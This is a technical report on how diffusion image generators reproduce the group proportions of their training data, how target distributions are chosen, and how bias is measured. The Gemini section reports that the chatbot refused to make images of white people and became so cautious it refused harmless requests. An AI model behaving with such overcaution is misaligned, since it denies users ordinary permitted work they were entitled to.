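# Reducing Bias in Image-Generating Diffusion Models: Constraints on the Output Distribution, Reweighting and Resampling

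## How a diffusion model reproduces the group proportions of its training data

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Developers train it on a large collection of images, and its outputs come to resemble that collection, including how often each kind of image occurs. Groups of people or classes of object that are rare in the collection are therefore rare in the outputs too. CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity faces, is mildly imbalanced. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro, 2024) reports that its images are 42% male and 58% female by label, and a model that fits CelebA well will produce roughly the same split.

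Perceived gender is a sensitive attribute here, meaning a property of an image whose frequency in the model's outputs is at issue. Images with the same value of this attribute form a group, and the group proportions are each group's share of the outputs. A correction tries to move these proportions to a target distribution, and choosing that target is a separate problem.

This report uses one small example, the 80/20 example, to compare methods numerically. In it, 80% of the training images belong to group A, the other 20% belong to group B, and the target is 50/50. The within-group distribution, meaning how images vary within A or within B, is already correct, so only the proportions need to change.

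### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later image models build on. A forward process takes a training image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of 1,000 steps. The noisy image at step $t$ can be written down directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

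Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so almost nothing of the image remains by the last step. The forward process involves no learning.

The network estimates $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Each training round draws an image, a step $t$ and noise $\epsilon$ at random, mixes the image and noise in proportions set by $t$, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the noise each would imply, weighted by the probability of that clean image given the noisy one.

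For an ideal network, the estimated noise is proportional to the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images: $\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The score points toward more common noisy images. Generation (the backward process) starts from pure noise, then repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds a little fresh noise until the image is clean.

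Running the process backwards requires only the score from the data. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) explains that, with the exact score and the right starting noise, the backward process passes through the same distributions as the forward one in reverse order and ends at the data distribution. In the 80/20 example, a perfect model therefore outputs 80% A and 20% B. Much the same is true of newer image generators that use flow matching, a variant in which the network learns a velocity from noise towards data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion and flow matching as descriptions of one underlying process, and *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) derives both training losses from the same likelihood objective.

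### What training minimises

The usual measure of how far a model's distribution $q$ lies from the data distribution $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If the data are 80% group A and 20% group B, and a model with perfect within-group distributions outputs both groups equally often, the model's divergence from the data is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.193$. With the two distributions swapped, it is 0.223. A model that never produced group B would have an infinite divergence from the data because, as Lai and colleagues note, the log ratio becomes infinite wherever the data have probability and the model has none. This objective therefore strongly discourages dropping the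 minority altogether, but it also discourages balancing the groups, because the 50/50 model wanted here has a higher divergence than the 80/20 model.

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the average log-probability that the model gives to the training images, because the remaining term, $\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(x)]$, does not depend on the model. Song and colleagues proved that, with a suitable weighting of the noise levels, the denoising loss is an upper bound on the KL divergence from data to model, up to constants that training cannot change. Developers often weight the noise levels differently. Ho and colleagues, for example, dropped the theoretically motivated weights because the images came out better without them. In the ideal case, the choice of weights does not affect group proportions, since the exact score minimises the loss under any positive weighting, but it could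 affect them when the network is imperfect.

### Where the proportions enter

Adding noise to an image does not change which group the image came from. At every noise level, then, 80% of the noisy images still descend from A and 20% from B. If $p_t^A$ and $p_t^B$ are the densities of noisy images from each group, the overall density is $p_t = 0.8\,p_t^A + 0.2\,p_t^B$. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

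$$\nabla\log p_t(x) = w_A(x)\,\nabla\log p_t^A(x) + w_B(x)\,\nabla\log p_t^B(x), \qquad w_B(x) = \frac{0.2\,p_t^B(x)}{0.8\,p_t^A(x)+0.2\,p_t^B(x)}$$

with $w_A = 1 - w_B$. By Bayes' rule, $w_B(x)$ is the probability that the noisy image $x$ came from group B. The ideal denoiser is thus an average of two denoisers, one for each group, and the training shares enter only through the weights. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, give the formula in this form, and *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise uses the posterior probabilities of the classes as weights.

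Some papers on bias, including *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* (Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh, 2026) and *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), explain skewed outputs by the same averaging but use the training share itself as the weight. That is exact only where the noisy image is equally probable under both groups. If the weights were fixed at 0.8 and 0.2 at every point, the backward process would not produce an 80/20 mix. For two simple bell-shaped groups, it would produce a single bump between them, made of images that belong to neither. The explanation still holds with the exact weights, because they average out to the training shares over all noisy images. Tiwary and colleagues also trained a model on a two-group toy distribution sampled at 10:90 and estimated weights of 0.12 and 0.88, close to the training shares.

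In a one-pixel version of the 80/20 example, every image in A has value −1 and every image in B has value +1. Noising multiplies the original value by $a$ (the $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ above) and adds Gaussian noise of variance $1-a^2$. Images from either group are equally likely to produce a noisy value of 0, so at that value the two densities cancel out of the formula and $w_B = 0.2$, B's share of the training data. The best estimate of the clean image is $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times(+1) = -0.6$, and the next denoising step moves towards A. In a corrected model $w_B = 0.5$, so the estimate and the score are both 0.

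Away from the midpoint, the weight depends on how much noise is left. The table gives the weight on group B in the 80/20 model and, after the arrow, in the corrected 50/50 model. A "typical" noisy image of a group has value $-a$ or $+a$.

| Signal left ($a$) | Typical of A | Midway | Typical of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (almost pure noise) | 0.199 → 0.499 | 0.200 → 0.500 | 0.201 → 0.501 |
| 0.60 | 0.075 → 0.245 | 0.200 → 0.500 | 0.435 → 0.755 |
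| 0.99 (almost clean) | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.200 → 0.500 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

Near pure noise, the weights equal the training shares for any image. Near the end of denoising, they are practically 0 or 1 except at the midpoint between the groups, where almost no image falls because it is by then seven standard deviations from either group. At $a = 0.60$, the skew in the training data visibly affects the result. A noisy image exactly where a typical B image would land still has a 57% probability of having come from A, and the denoiser weights its estimate accordingly.

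### When the group is settled

The generated proportions depend mainly on intermediate noise levels. At the start of generation, the table's gap between 0.2 and 0.5 applies to every image, but noise has made the two group scores nearly identical, so changing the weights used to average them has little effect. At the clean end, the group scores differ greatly, but the weights no longer depend on the shares. Near B's images, the density is 0.2 times B's own density, and differentiating the logarithm removes the constant 0.2.

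Dennehy and colleagues compare the scores of two-group mixtures with shares of 0.8 and 0.5, the same shares as in the running example. Without noise, the scores differ only in a region where images almost never fall, but at intermediate noise they differ where images are common. The researchers also trained a model on handwritten digits, 40% ones and 60% eights, and it reproduced the share of ones to within a relative error of 1%. When they changed the noise schedule so that generation spent much less time at the informative noise levels, the relative error rose to 31%, or about 12 percentage points. The digits looked about as good as before, so a model can apparently get its proportions badly wrong without any loss of quality in individual images. The test used two easily separable digits and a schedule designed to cause the failure, so the 31% does not estimate the error in ordinary image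 generators.

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) examines when during generation an image's group is decided. It considers stopping generation partway, copying the half-finished image, and letting both copies continue with independent noise. With two equally large classes, copies made early end up in the same class only about half the time. Copies made after a transition called speciation almost always do, because the class is fixed from then on. Experiments on several real image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, supported the predicted timing of this transition.

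Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, looked for the same effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model. They generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, added noise to each, removed it again, and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether perceived gender had stayed the same. It matched the original in over 80% of cases up to 80 noising steps, but in only roughly 50% at 84 steps. The test used one prompt and one automatic labeller. Still, such a narrow window matters for any method that intervenes during generation, because a small adjustment made after the window has passed no longer changes the group.

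Real models also depart from the ideal in other ways. Roos and colleagues found that changing the sampler settings, without changing the trained network, could raise or lower the bias in the outputs. When a model is given a text prompt, the relevant proportions are those among training images whose captions resemble the prompt, not those in the whole training set. Roos and colleagues cite a comparison by Seshadri and colleagues in which Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender skew of its training data. Much of this apparent exaggeration disappeared once the comparison accounted for the difference between detailed training captions and short, gender-neutral test prompts, but some remained.

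### Guidance

Most text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance, which *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced, rather than the plain score for a prompt. During training, the developer withholds the prompt or class label $c$ from some examples at random, so that one network learns the score both with and without it. Generation then follows $(1+w)\,\nabla\log p_t(x\mid c) - w\,\nabla\log p_t(x)$, which exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. The user sets the guidance scale $w$ to control how strongly the prompt steers generation. (Here $w=0$ gives the ordinary prompted model, while in the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) a scale of 0 switches the prompt off.) Higher scales yield images that match the prompt better and look cleaner, but vary less. Guided generation no longer samples from the distribution the model was trained to match, so its group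 proportions can drift as the user raises the scale, even if the underlying model has learned that distribution exactly.

### Where a correction can act

The 0.2 in the weight formula is a proportion in the training images, which the network learns during training and reproduces in the images it generates. Developers can correct it at any stage of this process. They can change the training data so that half of the images come from group B, or change the training loss so that errors on B images count for more. If a trained model already exists (the base model), they can adjust its trained weights with some further training. They can also alter the sampling process without changing the network, as Tiwary and colleagues do when they assign each half-finished image to a group and steer it toward that group. Or they can select among the finished images, discarding surplus images of group A.

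## Which group proportions an image generator should aim for

Every one of these corrections needs a target distribution, and so does any claim that a generator is biased. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, define bias as a group's share of the outputs minus its share in the target:

$$\mathrm{Bias}(a\mid y) = Q(a\mid y) - T(a\mid y)$$

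Here $a$ is a group, $y$ is the prompt, $Q$ gives the output shares at a particular guidance scale, and $T$ gives the target shares. In the 80/20 example, a model that outputs 20% group B has a bias of zero for B if the target is the data's shares, and −0.3 if the target is 50/50. If B made up 10% of some relevant population, the same model would have a bias of +0.1 relative to that population, and a critic could fairly complain that it shows B too often.

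### Four targets for "a photo of a nurse"

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 100 images of nurses with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that did not mention gender. An automatic classifier labelled 65% of the nurses from version 1.5 as women, and 58% of those from the later Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use, 87% of nurses are women. The worldwide figure is 85%, according to a World Health Organization study reported by The Week (2025). The table gives each model's surplus or shortfall of women in percentage points.

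| Target | Women in target | Version 1.5 | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +15 | +8 |
| Nurses worldwide | 85% | −20 | −27 |
| Nurses in the US | 87% | −22 | −29 |

Against equal shares, both models show too many women and the newer one comes closer. Against either workforce, both show too few and the newer one is further off. (With 100 images per model, a difference of seven points could be chance. The labeller and the wording matter too: Li, Chang and Chen, in *How Bias Binds*, used CLIP and a different prompt, and found that version 1.5's nurses were almost all of one gender.)

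Giving each group an equal share of the images does not carry past exclusion into new images. It also requires no statistics, so it is a reasonable fallback where no valid ones exist. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) uses equal shares for prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", because arrest records partly reflect how the police operate. The main difficulty is that the proportions depend on how the groups are defined. If the groups are White and Asian, half the images show Asian people. If South Asians and East Asians count as separate groups, two thirds do.

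Ordinary training already aims to match the group proportions in the training data, and doing so requires no group labels. These proportions are also the right baseline for testing whether a model exaggerates the skew in its data. They are hard to defend as a goal for the outputs, since they reflect which pictures people happened to post and caption. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites research that found stronger gender bias in online images than in the accompanying text. For the nurse prompt, the relevant figure is the share of women among training images with similar captions, which outsiders cannot check when a developer keeps the data private.

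Matching a real population's proportions makes a set of images accurate, and comparing the images with that population can reveal errors that a comparison with a 50/50 split understates. Women are 82% of US social workers but 22% of those that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated, which is 60 points below the real share and 28 below an equal one. But someone has to choose which population to match. Most nurses are men in 15 of 150 countries that reported figures, according to Down To Earth's *New WHO report warns of worsening global nursing shortage*. Job titles can also be ambiguous. Women are about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, and "cleaner" could mean either. The harder objection is that a workforce partly reflects who was kept out of it, so a generator that copies its proportions will keep showing the results of that exclusion.

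The last option is to let users choose the proportions. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, 2023) displays a model's gender, race and age shares for a prompt and lets the user edit them. Nizam and Davis let users pick equal shares, statistics that a language model looks up and cites sources for, or proportions of their own, and their system records the choice so that others can compare the outputs with it. User choice suits a question on which people reasonably disagree. A hospital trying to recruit men might want half its pictured nurses to be male, while a filmmaker depicting a 1950s ward might want almost none. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the same control would let a user remove a group altogether. Someone must also still choose a default, and many users will never change it.

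None of the four is right for every prompt. The 80/20 example uses equal shares to keep the arithmetic simple, but most correction methods accept other proportions.

### Frequency, association and quality

Group proportions do not describe what else appears in a group's images. A generator could show men and women equally often as nurses and still put every man in a doctor's coat. In the 80/20 example, raising B from 20% to 50% does not change the distribution of images within each group, so any stereotype in the images of B appears more often. Group proportions also do not measure image quality, since a model can show a group in the right proportion and render it badly.

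Associations between gender and other details in a prompt can also weaken a correction to frequency. Li, Chang and Chen point out that adding a phrase such as "wearing a pink hat" makes an image of an assistant more likely to show a woman. They tested SelfDisc, an earlier debiasing method, and measured imbalance on a scale where 0 is an even split. For "mechanic", SelfDisc reduced the imbalance from 0.96 to 0.09. When the prompts added clothing or objects, the imbalance fell only from 0.69 to 0.42.

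Some audits test for association directly. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) prompted five generators for everyday objects with and without a demographic group in the prompt, and found that the objects' appearance changed with the group. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 systems, and most of its prompts specify the person's sex, ethnicity or nationality, and job. Because these prompts fix the group, differences between the images are in how people look rather than in how often each group appears.

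### Formal definitions that conflict

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, define fairness for a different task: reconstructing a sharp image from a degraded one. An earlier program, PULSE, had turned a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Write $x^*$ for the true image, $y$ for its degraded version, $\hat x$ for the reconstruction and $c_i$ for a group. The four definitions are:

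| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity (RDP) | $\Pr(\hat x\in c_i\mid x^*\in c_i)$ is the same for every group |
| Proportional representation (PR) | $\Pr(\hat x\in c_i)=\Pr(x^*\in c_i)$ for every group |
| Conditional proportional representation (CPR) | $\Pr(\hat x\in c_i\mid y)=\Pr(x^*\in c_i\mid y)$ for every group and every $y$ |
| Symmetric pairwise error (SPE) | $\Pr(\hat x\in c_i,\,x^*\in c_j)=\Pr(\hat x\in c_j,\,x^*\in c_i)$ for every pair |

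Representation demographic parity (RDP) requires equal error rates across groups. Proportional representation (PR) requires the outputs to have the same group proportions as the inputs, and conditional proportional representation (CPR) requires this separately for each set of people whose photographs degrade to the same image $y$. Symmetric pairwise error (SPE) requires that, for any two groups A and B, as many members of A are reconstructed as B as the reverse. CPR implies SPE, and SPE implies PR.

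RDP and PR conflict whenever one group is a majority and the degraded images do not always reveal who belongs to it. The 80/20 example shows why. Suppose the program puts a fraction $e$ of each group into the wrong group, as RDP allows. Group B's share of the outputs is then

$$0.2(1-e)+0.8e = 0.2+0.6e,$$

which equals 0.2 only if there are no errors at all. With a 10% error rate, B rises to 26%. To keep B at 20%, the number of errors must be equal in both directions, $0.8\,e_A = 0.2\,e_B$, so members of B must suffer four times the error rate.

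Jalal and colleagues observed this with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. They shrank 500 photographs of dogs and 125 of cats to 8×8 pixels, then reconstructed them. PULSE got 101 cats and 10 dogs wrong. Their preferred method, posterior sampling, picks a reconstruction at random according to how probable each original is given the degraded image. It got similar numbers of each wrong, 70 cats and 59 dogs, but these were 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs.

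RDP is even harder to satisfy when groups are ambiguous. Suppose every Asian person in the data is either South Asian or East Asian, and the program sometimes confuses the two. If RDP holds for White, South Asian and East Asian people, all three groups have the same success rate. But if the groups are just White and Asian, reconstructing a South Asian person as East Asian counts as a success, so Asian people have a higher success rate than White people. A program that confuses the two Asian groups therefore can't satisfy RDP for both groupings. Jalal and colleagues prove that only perfect reconstruction satisfies RDP for every possible grouping.

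Posterior sampling, by contrast, is the only algorithm that satisfies CPR for every grouping without knowing what the groups are. Developers who prefer RDP can get it for one fixed set of non-overlapping groups by reweighting the groups before sampling. With two groups, each gets a weight of one half, which matches the 50/50 target in the running example. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that proportional representation involves a value judgement. It treats individuals equally, which conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention.

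A text prompt has no true image behind it, so RDP and SPE do not apply directly, but PR and CPR roughly do. If the prompt is treated as $y$, CPR requires pictures of nurses to have the same group proportions as the nurses in some population. With such proportions, a group's share also equals the sum of its subgroups' shares however the groups are split, which is not true when every group gets an equal share.

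### Gemini in February 2024

Google added a feature for generating images of people to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024 and paused it about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to generate images of white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. Raghavan said the tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Only the first fault concerns the target distribution. Variety is a defensible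 aim for football players, but Google was wrong to apply it to prompts that already determined who should appear.

Google first paused the feature, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before it returned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff to expect structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more evaluation and adversarial testing, according to Michigan Public (2024). Raghavan did not say in his post what proportions Gemini had aimed for or would aim for.

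One remedy is to choose the target separately for each prompt. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) measures the largest deviation between the outputs and a reference collection, and lets the collection depend on the prompt. The test case is a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were women. After a correction towards gender balance, Stable Diffusion's images scored 0.03 against equal shares, where 0 is a perfect match, but 0.32 against the top 100 Google Images results for the prompt, which mostly showed women. The search results must still have included a fair number of men, because balanced images should score about 0.5 or more against a collection of women only.

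### Recent audits of image generators

Gupta and Brown's full study covers 20 occupations and 8,000 images, and the classifier labelled 76.4% of the images as men. Half of the occupations are traditionally male and half traditionally female, and women's share of jobs averages about 50% across them. The last two columns are averages over occupations, in percentage points.

| Stable Diffusion version | Men | Distance from 50/50 | Shortfall of women against US workforce |
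|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 |

The newest of these versions improved on the oldest if the target is the share of women and men in each job in the workforce, but not if the target is equal shares. The improvement came mainly from showing more women in jobs that women mostly hold. The pilots in its images became 98% male.

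These are open models, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium dates from 2024. Balestri tested two newer commercial systems in January 2026 with 3,200 images from neutral prompts such as "a person". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women, while GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. The OpenAI model's results depended heavily on wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone". The classifier labeled about 96% of the people from each system as white. That is far above the white share under either equal shares or the world's population, so the choice between those two targets hardly affects the verdict here.

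In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), 73.9% of Midjourney's images for gender-neutral occupation prompts showed a man. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the work instead.

Other results are less one-sided. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared five generators in English and German and found that DALL-E 3 was balanced by gender while FLUX.1-dev favoured women. Unlike an earlier comparison with US labour statistics, *BAFIS* found no added gender bias relative to German employment figures. The different reference population may explain part of this discrepancy, but the two studies also tested different models. The prompt's language made a large difference to ethnicity. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's faces were 68% white with English prompts and 97% white with German ones.

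Asking for diversity in the prompt is unreliable. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that it made Imagen 4's images much more diverse and DALL-E 3's only slightly more diverse, while Grok-2 Image often overcorrected and produced uniform images. Nizam and Davis saw a similar overshoot when they gave two existing debiasing methods a target of one third each for light, medium and dark skin. One of them, EntiGen, produced 77% to 93% dark-skinned people depending on the status of the occupation, which was further from the target than the uncorrected model. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions, which mention dark skin more often than light skin, so asking for dark skin changes the image a lot and asking for light skin changes it very little.

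## Measuring group proportions and image quality

To check a generator against a target, an auditor generates a set of images, assigns each one to a group, and compares the groups' shares with the target. The prompt, guidance scale and sampler settings must stay fixed because each can change the shares. For example, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion portraits by perceived gender, and found 23% women for the prompt "one person" but 55% for "a person". An audit of several prompts should also compare each prompt with its own target before averaging. If 80% of a model's nurses and 20% of its pilots are women, the average is 50% even though neither prompt is close to an even split.

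Labelling by hand is slow, so most studies use an attribute classifier, a model that assigns generated images to groups. It can be a network trained on labelled photographs or a general image-text model such as CLIP. Both classify images by appearance, without information about anyone's identity.

### Distance from the target

As before, $Q(a)$ is group $a$'s share of the outputs and $T(a)$ is its target share. Researchers use several formulas to combine the differences between these shares into one number. The table gives the results for the 80/20 example and for a second case, in which ten groups have equal target shares but one never appears and the other nine appear equally often.

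| Measure | Formula | 80/20 against 50/50 | One of ten groups missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap from target | $\max_a \lvert Q(a)-T(a)\rvert$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Largest gap between groups | $\max_{a,b} \lvert Q(a)-Q(b)\rvert$ | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_a \lvert Q(a)-T(a)\rvert$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence, target first | $\sum_a T(a)\ln\frac{T(a)}{Q(a)}$ | 0.223 | infinite |
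| KL divergence, outputs first | $\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{T(a)}$ | 0.193 | 0.105 |
| L2 distance | $\sqrt{\sum_a (Q(a)-T(a))^2}$ | 0.424 | 0.105 |

*Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) defines both the largest gap between groups and the largest gap from the target. The gap from the target works for any proportions, but the gap between groups only makes sense when the target is equal shares. Total variation is the easiest of these measures to interpret because it is the fraction of outputs that would have to change group to reach the target. The KL divergence with the target as its first argument, which Khalafi and colleagues use in their constraints, is the only one that becomes infinite when a group disappears.

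Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, call the L2 distance the fairness discrepancy. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, take their bias measure from that work but print it differently:

$$\mathrm{Bias}=\sum_z\left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ref}}}[p(z\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[p(z\mid x)]\right\rVert_2$$

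Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability that image $x$ belongs to group $z$, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference set (a small collection of images drawn from the desired distribution), and $p_\theta$ is the model. Each term in the sum is a single number, so its L2 norm is its absolute value. As written, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the 80/20 example, which is twice the total variation. Choi and colleagues' version takes the norm over all groups at once, which gives 0.424. Comparing "bias" scores across papers therefore requires knowing which version each paper computed.

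Percentage improvements also depend on the measure used. If a correction raises group B from 20% to 35%, it closes half the gap to the 50% target, and every measure in the table except KL divergence falls by 50%. KL divergence, with the target as its first argument, falls by 79%, from 0.223 to 0.047. The group shares are more informative than any of these measures, and for two groups there is little reason to report anything else.

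### Errors in the attribute classifier

Suppose that the classifier recognises 95% of the images in group B but also assigns 10% of group A's images to B. If B's true share is 20%, the measured share is

$$0.20\times0.95+0.80\times0.10=0.27.$$

This classifier labels 91% of the images correctly, but it overestimates B's share by seven percentage points. It mislabels 10% of A's images as B and 5% of B's images as A. Because most images come from A, the first kind of mistake is far more common, so the two kinds don't cancel out.

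With detection rate $d$, false-positive rate $f$ and true share $p$, the measured share is $m=dp+f(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{m-f}{d-f},\qquad\text{here}\qquad \frac{0.27-0.10}{0.95-0.10}=0.20.$$

By the same formula, the measured gain is smaller than the true gain. If B's true share rises from 20% to 50%, its measured share rises from 27% to 52.5%, a gain of 25.5 points instead of 30. A developer who tuned the model until the classifier measured an even split would stop when B's true share was 47%.

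Teo and colleagues' method, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), applies this inversion. It averages the measured share over 30 batches of 400 images, then corrects that average and both ends of its 95% confidence interval with the same formula. To test the method on generated images with known groups, Teo and colleagues had people label about 9,000 images from each of two GANs (generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator), in addition to the Stable Diffusion portraits. The table gives the share of women under three of their set-ups.

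| Generator and classifier | Average accuracy | Labelled by people | Raw estimate | CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 97% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 86% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual", CLIP | 98.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |

For the first row, the uncorrected 95% interval ran from 60.2% to 61.8%, which excludes the true value. More images would have narrowed the interval but not corrected the error.

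Teo and colleagues conclude that errors of this size cast doubt on earlier results. The raw estimate in the first row is off by 5% of the true share, while some published methods had reported relative improvements in fairness of less than 3%. This is a good reason to distrust the reported levels but weaker evidence against the improvements. If a classifier makes errors at the same rates on two models' outputs, the measured difference between the models is $d-f$ times the true one. For the ResNet-18 classifier that factor is 0.93, so the difference shrinks slightly and keeps its sign. The classifier would have to err at different rates on the two models' images to produce a spurious improvement, which could happen if the correction also changed how the images look.

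CLEAM has a similar weakness because it uses error rates measured on real photographs. Teo and colleagues found that these rates were close to those on generated images for the models they tested, but Choi and colleagues warn that accurate classifiers can have blind spots on generated images. In the example above, if the false-positive rate on generated images were 12% and the auditor assumed 10%, the corrected share would be 21.9%. Labelling a few hundred of the model's outputs by hand would reveal such a difference.

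### Attributes without a clear boundary

Some classifier errors come from the attribute being classified. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's group proportions drift from those of its training data. They trained diffusion models, without prompts or guidance, on celebrity faces from CelebA and clothing images from DeepFashion. They then used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated images and a held-out set of real ones, so that its errors would affect both sets.

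The drift was small. On CelebA, the average difference fell to 0.71 percentage points for attributes such as perceived gender, eyeglasses and baldness, and was 3.25 points for attributes such as youth, smiling and wavy hair. On DeepFashion, the corresponding figures were 0.98 and 4.73 points.

Zhang and colleagues trace the difference between the two kinds of attribute to the classifier's decision boundary, the cut-off score that determines an image's label. Few faces are borderline cases of wearing eyeglasses, but many are borderline cases of smiling. If all generated faces score slightly lower than real ones, the share that changes label is roughly the size of the shift times the density of images at the cut-off. A shift of 0.2 units changes the share by 0.2 percentage points if the density is 0.01 per unit, but by 3 percentage points if the density is 0.15.

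The explanation is convincing, but Zhang and colleagues used this same density to sort the attributes into the two kinds, so the grouping is not independent evidence for it. The explanation probably also applies to skin tone when an audit divides a continuous range into light, medium and dark. A change of a few points in such an audit may reflect slightly different lighting. Reporting the whole distribution of scores, or repeating the count with a different cut-off, would show how much the result depends on the boundary.

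The small drift supports the idea that diffusion models mostly reproduce their training proportions. However, Zhang and colleagues excluded prompts and guidance, so this result does not apply to text-to-image systems.

### How many images to generate

Even with a perfect classifier, a finite sample gives only an estimate of a group's share. The standard error of a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a 50% share, this is 5 points for 100 images, 1.6 points for 1,000 and 0.5 points for 10,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a model with 47% of 1,000 images in group B could well be balanced. When comparing two models with 1,000 images each, the difference must exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

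Correcting for classifier error widens the interval, because the formula divides by $d-f$, which is less than 1. In the running example, with 1,000 images, the standard error rises from 1.4 points for the measured 27% to 1.65 points for the corrected 20%. This assumes that the auditor knows the error rates exactly. If the 10% false-positive rate came from only 200 hand-labelled images of group A, uncertainty about that rate would add an error of about 2 points, which is larger than the sampling error.

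Chance differences also push distances from the target upward, because these distances cannot be negative. With ten groups and 1,000 images, a perfectly balanced generator would have an average measured total variation of about 0.04. The bias measure of Kim and colleagues is also affected by chance in the reference set. In their smallest test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, this set had 500 images drawn at random from balanced data. Chance differences in the reference set alone would give a perfectly balanced generator a score of about 0.11. Such scores need a baseline from real balanced images, sampled in the same numbers.

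### FID and the balanced reference set

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, converts each image into 2,048 numbers called features. FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features for real reference images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

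$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}$$

A lower score is better, and the score is zero when the means and covariances match. The score also depends on the number of images. One of Kim and colleagues' models scored 4.5 with 50,000 generated images, the usual number, and 20.4 with 1,000.

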